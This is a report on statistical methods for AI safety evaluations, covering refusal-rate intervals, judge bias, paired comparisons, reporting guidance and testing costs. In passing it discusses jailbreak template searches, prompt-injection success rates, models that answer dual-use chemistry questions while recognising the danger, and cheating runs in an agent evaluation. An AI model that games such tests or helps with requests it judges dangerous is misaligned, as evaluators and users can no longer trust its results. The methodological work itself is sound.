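A random subset of responses is useful for checking common problems, but if 1% of responses are harmful, a subset of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no harmful ones. Approved researchers should therefore get every response that the judge flagged, plus a random sample of those it marked safe. CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't share any transcripts should at least publish their test settings and how they reviewed the transcripts.

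Evaluators can later use withheld items to check for contamination. Suppose an evaluator splits 500 requests at random and publishes half of them. A year later, a new model complies with five of the 250 published requests and 20 of the 250 withheld ones. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.003. Since the split was random, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, and the published requests have probably influenced the model's training. The 8% rate on the withheld half is then the better estimate of how often the model complies with new requests of this kind.

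## What reporting guidance asks for and what reports contain

In 2026, several government bodies published non-binding advice on how to evaluate language models and report the results. They agree that scores should be reported with a measure of uncertainty, but most of the detailed advice concerns tests of ability.

### Which safety tests the guidance covers

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not appear to have published a final version. The draft's practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI, the NIST center behind the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,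 or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

The draft focuses on what models can do, although NIST says in it that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Its most direct successor is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026. The network's members are nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, and the European Union. They wrote the document for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically scored tests, and it leaves out both the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also excludes these types of evaluation:

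| Excluded type | Example | Other guidance the network names |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and safeguard tests, including automated refusal tests | Sending 500 harmful requests before and after safety training | None |
| Propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Asking a fine-tuned model about self-interested behavior | None |
| Expert assessments | Specialists judging whether a model can do professional work | None |
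| Agent tests | Customer service tasks carried out with software tools | AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two research papers |
| Human uplift studies | Comparing people who use a model with people who use only a web search | A RAND paper |
| Open-world evaluations | Long, messy tasks outside a fixed benchmark | A 2026 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues |

The first two rows include most of the experiments in the earlier sections, and the network names no alternative for those. A safety team can still use much of the advice, because the standard error of a refusal rate is calculated the same way as that of an accuracy score. The network also says that many of its practices apply to agent tests. Advice on interpretation is harder to replace. An evaluator who follows the document carefully will have an interval for the refusal rate but no guidance on whether that interval applies to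 attackers who adapt their requests.

NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps. On November 24, its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, with comments open until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post on the ISED website has the widest scope, because its principles apply to any evaluation, including jailbreak tests. The post is short and gives far less detail than the other two documents. OpenAI's playbook, described in the previous section, is also relevant to safety tests because it concerns outside evaluations of frontier models.

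NIST has also drafted rules for the public documents that accompany a model. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the July draft of NIST AI 300-1, proposes templates for describing models and datasets. NIST plans to submit AI 300-1 to the international standards process. The draft uses "shall" for what a document must contain before its publisher can claim that it conforms, but the word does not create a legal duty.

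The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so a filter that blocks harmful outputs is not part of the model. Amironesei and Dunietz left the documentation of whole systems for later because they consider that practice less mature. But safety results often describe a model and its safeguards together. Anthropic, for example, measured a 1.4% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards in place. A template for the model alone has no obvious place for that number, even though users interact with the whole system.

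The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, comes closest to a requirement. The network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity (that the results hold outside the test).

### What the three main documents recommend

The AI 800-2 entries in this table come from a comment on the draft by Princeton University researchers, who quote and summarize its practices.

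| Practice | NIST AI 800-2, draft | International network | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Analyze it statistically, including variation between responses and between items | Report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations |
| Repeated runs | Choose the number of trials per item by weighing cost against uncertainty | Run several trials per item and document the number | Make clear whether the result concerns one try or many |
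| Comparisons | Design the test so that results are comparable | Use the same scoring rules and judges for every model | Check whether the confidence intervals overlap |
| Per-item data | Consider reporting item-level results; releasing transcripts is an emerging practice | Keep full logs of responses and verdicts | Share as much as is safe |
| Worst cases | A possible focus for high-stakes assessments | Use worst-case statistics for risk assessment | No specific advice |

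#### Uncertainty

The network covers uncertainty in one sentence, in a list of common problems to look for when debugging a test. A report could satisfy that sentence with a standard error for the same 200 requests, a standard error for new requests, or an interval that ignores clusters. The AI 800-2 draft is more precise because it separates the two sources of variation, which NIST AI 800-3 covers in full.

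The Canadian institute does state the population it has in mind. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval of 74% to 89% describes performance on similar questions. The Wilson formula gives this interval and is a sensible choice for a test of that size, but the post doesn't name the method, and a reader who checked the numbers with the usual formula would get 76% to 90%.

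The institute's definition is slightly wrong, however. ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from repeating the evaluation with different questions. A confidence interval is meant to cover the model's long-run score, and repeat scores need a wider range because the second test has its own sampling error. A score on 100 new questions would fall outside the first interval about 17% of the time, and the range that should contain 95% of repeat scores is about 73% to 93%. A developer who used the narrower range to check a rerun would raise too many false alarms.

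Some of the network's other advice makes intervals wider because it leaves fewer items for the final result. The network warns evaluators not to report results on the items they used to adjust their prompts and settings, and calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

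With 200 harmful requests, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final result. At a harmful rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 2.1 points with all 200 requests to between 3.9 and 4.7. The network accepts that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning. A safety team that sends fixed requests to a model with fixed settings has nothing to tune and can use all 200. A team that searches for the best jailbreak template needs separate requests for the final measurement, because the winning template's score on the requests used to choose it will be too high.

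#### Repeated runs

No document in the table sets a minimum number of responses per item. The network recommends several trials, suggests a small pilot to limit costs, and warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero. The Princeton researchers think NIST's wording is too weak and want NIST to warn that a single run does not show that a model can do something reliably.

Their objection is strongest for agents and rare failures. For an overall average, adding items is usually a better use of the same budget than repeating runs, so requiring a minimum number of runs for every test could make some tests less precise. Requiring every report to state the number of runs would be easier to defend.

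The network lists the average, success in any of k tries and the majority result as options for combining runs, and asks evaluators to document which one they used. The majority result hides rare failures, as it did for model B, but the network does not warn evaluators about this.

#### Comparisons

The network distinguishes scoring responses from generating them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ if the goal is to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. For a before-and-after safety test, keeping the prompts the same is usually better, since the developer wants to know what the intervention changed.

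Neither the network nor the Canadian institute explains paired differences, the most useful technique for this kind of test. The Canadian post compares two models, which answered 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, by checking whether their intervals overlap. It concludes that the models may not differ. That is correct here, because even if the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly plus four more, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.125.

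But checking whether intervals overlap is unreliable, as the section on small test sets explained. With 830 and 870 correct out of 1,000, the intervals overlap, although even an unpaired test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.012. ISED's advice would be better if it asked for an interval around the difference.

Both documents also recommend that people check automated scoring. The network asks them to check a representative sample, which works well when passes and failures are both common. In a safety test where 2% of responses are harmful, a representative sample of 100 would contain only about two harmful responses, so evaluators need to check flagged and unflagged responses separately.

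#### Per-item data and discarded settings

The network describes summary statistics as insufficient on their own and asks evaluators to retain full logs, including the judge's, but an evaluator could do this and still publish only an average. NIST goes a little further by asking evaluators to consider reporting item-level results, though it leaves the decision to them. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents. A blanket requirement to publish transcripts would go too far, because there are good reasons to limit who can see them, as the previous section explained.

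The network's advice on discarded settings is easier to apply. It asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they rejected and why. If they also published the number of settings they tried, readers could judge how much of a high score came from picking the best one. The network's glossary also lists preregistration as best practice, meaning that researchers agree on their methods before they collect data. Readers would then notice if a team chose an equivalence margin or a favorable judge afterwards.

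### What published benchmark results contain

Published work falls well short of even the basic advice. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed more than 440 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it does not show how often developers include intervals when they later report their own models' scores.

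Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at those later scores in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a public site that combines results from leaderboards, evaluation software and the Every Eval Ever archive, and flags what is missing. The site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

| Gap | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed for a rerun | 96.5% of 50,461 |
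| Results with no temperature | 93.9% |
| Results with no limit on response length | 95.6% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% of 28 fields |
| Combinations of model and benchmark reported by only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |

Nobody can rerun a test faithfully without its "basic settings". For most tests, these are only the temperature and the length limit. Agent tests also need details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's run, and the site had neither for any agent result.

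The developers' own results were the least complete. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which the site had results from both the developer and an outside party. On average, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%.

These percentages describe what reached the site, which may be less than what the developers published. A developer might give the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the archive. The 10.7% figure, which corresponds to three of the 28 fields, may be especially incomplete because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record describing how the benchmark was built. For the other two thirds, much of the documentation would look missing even if the original paper covered it. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record, which is fair for someone comparing models on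 a leaderboard but less fair as a judgment of the papers behind the benchmarks.

The site also has little information about the practices in the earlier sections. Its reproducibility checks do not require error bars, and its check for missing settings does not include seeds. No benchmark on the site has a link to a preregistration, though the field for one is new.

#### When two organizations test the same model

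Comparing scores from different organizations is one of the few ways to see how much the setup matters. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%.

Only 7.2% of the model and benchmark combinations with more than one reporting party showed such a gap. The threshold ignores sampling error. If it means five percentage points, the scores from two runs of model B on the same 200 requests would differ by more than that about 8% of the time by chance, and more often on a test with fewer items. An interval for each difference would separate gaps due to chance from those that need an explanation.

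Safety benchmarks do better than others on independent reporting. Only 0.8% of their results came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. The site relies on public records, so this is only weak evidence about the private safety tests that developers describe in system cards.

#### Recent safety results

DualChem, a new benchmark, shows what per-item data can add to an average. The data company Scale AI developed it with CAISSI to test models on chemistry questions that could have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models on its 600 questions, and FedScoop reports that the best were about 67% accurate. If the questions are independent, the 95% interval for that score is roughly 63% to 71%, so models that score a few points apart may be equally accurate.

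Scale also compared each model's assessment of a question with its response. Even when models identified a possible dangerous use, they usually answered. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when they judged the risk high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. Separate averages for recognizing risk and for refusing could not have shown this, because the finding depends on matching the two results for each question. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot be trained on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

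For frontier models, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the previous section, come closest to meeting the guidance. They include an estimate for each of the three ways of treating the cheating runs, and intervals for two of them.

The prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 also include more than a single average, with separate rates by environment and number of attempts. The zero successes in 200 attempts in the coding environment still need an upper bound. If the attempts were independent, the one-sided 95% bound would be 1.5%. If a single attacker used each failure to design the next attempt, the whole series would count as one trial under Kaur's argument, and the bound would be 95%. The report therefore has to explain how the attacker chose the attempts, as well as how many there were, for a reader to interpret the zero.

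## What each practice costs and what it reveals

Few evaluators have the resources for every practice, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open question which to prioritize when resources are short. The answer depends on how many model calls, how much space on the page and how much of the researcher's time each practice takes. The times in this table are rough estimates for a team that has saved every score with an item identifier and a cluster label.

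| Practice | Extra model calls | Page space | Researcher time | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | None | One bracket | Minutes | How far chance could have moved the average |
| Clustered standard error | None | The number of clusters | Minutes | Whether near-copies made the result look too precise |
| Paired difference, with repaired and newly broken items | None | One row | Minutes | New failures behind an improved average |
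| Repeated responses | Multiplied by the number of responses | One or two columns | Minutes | Requests that fail only sometimes |
| Plot with one point per item, or quantiles | None beyond the repeated responses | A figure, or three columns | Hours | Whether a few items account for the result |
| Several prompt templates | Up to one full test per template | One line | Hours, to write and check them | How much the wording matters |
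| A second judge | One more judgment per response | One line | Days, if people label responses too | How much the scoring matters |
| Several training seeds | A new training run and a new test for each | One line | Days or weeks | Whether a training method works dependably |
| Release of per-item outputs | None | A link | Days, mostly to review hazards | Whatever the paper left out |

The practices in the first three rows take little work only if the team kept the individual scores. A team that saved only averages would have to rerun the whole test.

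### The price of 600 responses and of 15,000

A test of 300 items in two conditions takes 600 responses. With five templates per item and five responses per template, it takes 15,000, and a judge has to score every one.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026). Suppose both versions of the tested model cost the same as Sol, each prompt has 500 tokens and each response has 1,000. Suppose too that Sol is the judge, with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per verdict. A response then costs 1.1 cents and a judgment 0.6 cents, so the small test costs about $10 and the large one $255. Models that reason at length before answering cost more. At 10,000 output tokens per response, the large test would cost about $1,600.

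A cheaper judge reduces this cost. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives Luna's price as $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, which would bring the 15,000 judgments down from $90 to $4.50. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a similar price per verdict, about $12 for all 50,760 judge calls in its safety test. Batch processing, in which the provider handles requests in bulk instead of answering immediately, also saves money. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at half price in batches.

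Agents are far more expensive because they normally reread the whole transcript at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, including 500 that the model writes. It reads 2.55 million tokens in total. With GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the run costs about $21. If all the earlier text qualifies for Astra's reused-input price of $0.40 per million, the cost falls to about $2.80. A Sol judge that reads the final transcript adds 20 cents, for a total of roughly $3.

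At that price, 600 runs cost $1,800 and 15,000 cost $45,000. These figures come from list prices and assumed lengths, so a team should time and price a few of its own runs first. Batching helps less with agent runs, since each step has to wait for the one before.

### Using a sample-size formula to divide a budget

Before spending anything, a researcher can estimate how many items a comparison needs. Miller gives this formula for a paired test:

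n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. The two z values are 1.96, for a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.84, for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. The square of their sum is about 7.85. ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' long-run scores. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of single responses from each model, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per item.

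In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the responses have no randomness, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 items. The value 1/9 is a small error. Miller derives it from two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but that correlation gives 1/12, which requires about 727 items. A correlation of one third would give 1/9.

The omitted randomness in sampling responses matters much more. If each model gave one sampled response per item, with a variance of 1/6, the same formula would give a required sample size of about 3,900 items.

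The formula can also give the smallest detectable difference for a fixed number of items. For a test with 198 items and the same response variance, Miller calculates that going from one to ten responses per item lowers that difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Four responses already lower it to 8.8, and no number of responses could lower it below 6.6. For agent runs at $3 each, going from one to ten responses would raise the cost from about $1,200 to $11,900.

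Safety tests often need fewer items to detect the same absolute difference because most requests get the same verdict in both conditions. In the example of 500 requests before and after an intervention, the differences had a variance of 0.0691. Detecting the 3-point reduction found there would take 603 requests, so the test was slightly too small. But 3 points was a quarter of the original rate. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 1,560 requests if 1.5% of them improved and 0.5% got worse. When items come in clusters, these request counts must be multiplied by the design effect.

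The developer can use the same formula to divide a fixed budget. Suppose the developer has a budget for 3,000 responses, or 1,500 per condition, and response randomness causes 80% of the 0.0691. Suppose also that writing and checking a new request costs $5 of someone's time.

| Items | Responses per item in each condition | Detectable difference | Cost of model calls | Cost of writing the items |
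|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 1.9 points | $51 | $7,500 |
| 500 | 3 | 2.2 points | $51 | $2,500 |
| 300 | 5 | 2.6 points | $51 | $1,500 |
| 150 | 10 | 3.2 points | $51 | $750 |

If the items already exist, the first row is best. If someone has to write them, 500 items with three responses each give nearly the same precision for about a third of the money. The last row costs even less, but 150 requests cover fewer kinds of harm, and the formula does not include that loss.

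The variances have to come from earlier data or a pilot with at least two responses per item. Messing suggests that a pilot of about 180 calls (30 items, two prompt wordings and three repetitions) can identify the largest source of error for less than $1. Estimating the size of each source takes a larger pilot, which costs about $16. Both prices are for short text tasks. An agent pilot of 180 runs would cost over $500 at the price above.

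### Cheaper designs

The test with 15,000 responses is usually wasteful. These are some alternatives for the same 300 items and two conditions, using the variances from the last table and treating the templates as a fixed list:

| Design | Responses | Cost, short responses | Cost, agent runs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, one response | 600 | $10 | $1,800 | 1.5 points |
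| The same, plus four other templates on a random 60 items | 1,080 | $18 | $3,240 | 1.5 points |
| Five templates on every item, one response each | 3,000 | $51 | $9,000 | 0.9 points |
| Five templates on every item, five responses each | 15,000 | $255 | $45,000 | 0.7 points |

The second design is a coarse check on the wording. If changing the template changes the verdict on 15% of items, the difference between two templates on 60 items has a standard error of 5 points, so the check reliably detects only shifts of about 14 points or more. It is still useful for agents, where the full design is infeasible. The researcher has to choose the 60 items at random.

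For short responses, the third design offers the best tradeoff between calls and information. It measures every template on every item with a fifth of the calls of the full design. It does not show whether an item failed in one template because of the wording or by chance. Collecting a second response to a random 60 items in each template would estimate how much of the variation is due to chance, using 600 more calls.

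Researchers can also save money on judging by having a cheap model score all 15,000 responses and a stronger one rescore only the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. Rescoring 1,500 flagged responses and 1,000 others with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $60, compared with $360 for scoring all 15,000.

### Software that does the calculations

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for running evaluations. Adding one argument in Inspect turns the ordinary standard error into a clustered one, according to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*. Inspect also calculates Wilson intervals, any-of-k and all-of-k rates, and agreement between judges.

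It is convenient, but users still have to choose how to cluster questions and compare models. The documentation's example clusters questions by category, and it suggests comparing models by whether their intervals overlap. Both are usually poor choices for a safety test, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* explains how Inspect can cap the time, messages, tokens or cost of each item an agent attempts. A cap limits spending but can change the result. An agent that reached its cost limit halfway through a harmful task did not refuse it, so the log should record that outcome separately from refusals.

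Inspect's built-in metrics describe one model at a time. For a paired comparison, a researcher can export Inspect's logs as tables and pass them to the *evalci* library, which needs only three columns (item, model and score). One of its functions returns the paired difference, its interval and a p-value. Another compares every pair of models and corrects for multiple comparisons.

The sample-size function in *evalci* needs care because its default formula assumes two separate samples. To detect a fall from 12% to 9%, that formula gives about 1,600 requests per condition, compared with 603 for the paired test. A simulation option accounts for shared difficulty, though *evalci* describes the results as only indicative.

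The library's own case study compared nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant after correction. Only the average scores were public, so the comparison had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test on the per-item results might have confirmed some of those three gaps without any new model calls.

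### Do the extra numbers help readers?

Extra statistics can make tables unreadable, and a reader could easily miss the one number that matters. A table comparing ten models has ten numbers if it reports only averages. Adding both ends of an interval, a median, a 90th percentile and a worst-tenth average for each model makes 60, and repeating them all for five templates makes 300.

This is a good reason to be selective in the main text, but not to leave the numbers out altogether. Miller suggests putting standard errors in parentheses, which needs no extra columns. The main table can hold the results that bear on the paper's claim, and the rest can go in an appendix or a data file. If the same model is safer under all five templates, one sentence with their range is enough, but if the safer model depends on the template, those results belong in the main table.

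A more serious objection is that narrow error bars make an invalid test look trustworthy. In the earlier example of a judge checked by hand, the judge's rate of harmful responses was 12% and the corrected rate was 15.2%. With 500 responses, the interval around the judge's figure is 9.2% to 14.8%. With 5,000, it would be 11.1% to 12.9%, which looks much more convincing, but both intervals exclude the corrected rate.

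Messing notes that averaging over judges that share a bias does not remove the bias. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns that standard error bars reflect only sampling noise and do not account for a badly calibrated judge. It recommends starting with 50 to 100 trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge, and provides a tool that corrects the scores and widens the interval accordingly.

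Dropping the error bars would not make the test more valid, though. Once the sampling error is smaller than the judge's likely bias, researchers should use the next hour to label responses or check the requests rather than collect more responses. The caption should also list the sources of error that the interval includes.

Extra summaries also give authors more chances to pick a flattering one. With four summaries, five templates and three judges, a team has 60 versions of each result to choose from. Messing cites a 2025 paper by Baumann and colleagues, which tested 2,361 hypotheses using labels from language models. Deliberately choosing the model, prompt and settings to distort the results could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects. In Messing's own simulation of the safety test, a developer who tried ten setups and published the best gained about 6 percentage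 points.

An analysis plan fixed in advance removes most of this freedom. The network goes further than usual preregistration by having evaluators write and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. For a safety test, one page is enough to list the items and clusters, the number of responses, the main comparison, and the template, judge and summary that will produce the headline result. The plan should also cover how the team will treat missing responses and when it will stop collecting data.

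A vague plan leaves the choices open, and a team can run the test privately before writing its plan. Because red-teaming is exploratory, people need room to follow up a surprising success, which a rigid plan would not allow. They can label the result exploratory and confirm it on new requests. Releasing the per-item scores provides a second check.

### A minimum set for a short paper

A short paper with one response per item can report five things without collecting any more responses:

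1. The numbers of items, clusters and responses, with the exact model, temperature, template and judge. Every other figure depends on these.
2. The harmful rate with a 95% interval, clustered if the items come in groups. If there were no failures, an upper bound replaces it.
3. The paired difference between conditions with its interval, and the numbers of repaired and newly broken items. An average alone could hide new failures.
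4. The judge's errors on about 100 responses labeled by people, drawn from both flagged and unflagged ones in each condition. This is the only item on the list that addresses bias.
5. Per-item scores under anonymous identifiers, so that others can check the first three.

This takes perhaps two days of work, mostly labeling, and less than half a page in the paper. The list leaves out plots and quantiles because they need more than a single pass-or-fail response per item. The claim then covers only one template and one judge, and the paper has to state that limit. A paper that recommends a training method also has to report the result of each of several training runs.

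### A fuller set for a deployment decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model should add the following, because a mistake would affect everyone who uses it:

| Addition | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that states the largest acceptable increase in harm and the sample size needed to rule it out | A small test finds "no change" too easily | Time before the test |
| At least five responses per item at the temperature used in the product, with the any-of-five rate | Some users will keep trying | Five times the calls |
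| Several templates, with a rerun of the worst | Attackers choose their own wording | Little, if each of the five responses uses a different template |
| Two judges from different developers, and more human labels | One judge's blind spot could decide the release | Days of labeling |
| Results for each type of harm | A better average can hide more help with weapons | More items of each type |
| The worst-tenth average and the requests behind it | The developer learns whether to fix particular requests or filter all outputs | Reading time |
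| Full records for an outside reviewer | The developer has a stake in the answer | Secure access and review |

Testing 1,000 requests in two conditions, with five responses each, takes 10,000 responses and costs about $170 at the earlier prices. The same design with 200 agent tasks takes 2,000 runs and costs about $6,000. With 100 requests per type of harm, the 1,000-request test could reliably detect only changes of about 4.4 points or more within one type, so the developer should write more requests for the most dangerous types. Extra training seeds are unnecessary for a decision about one finished model.
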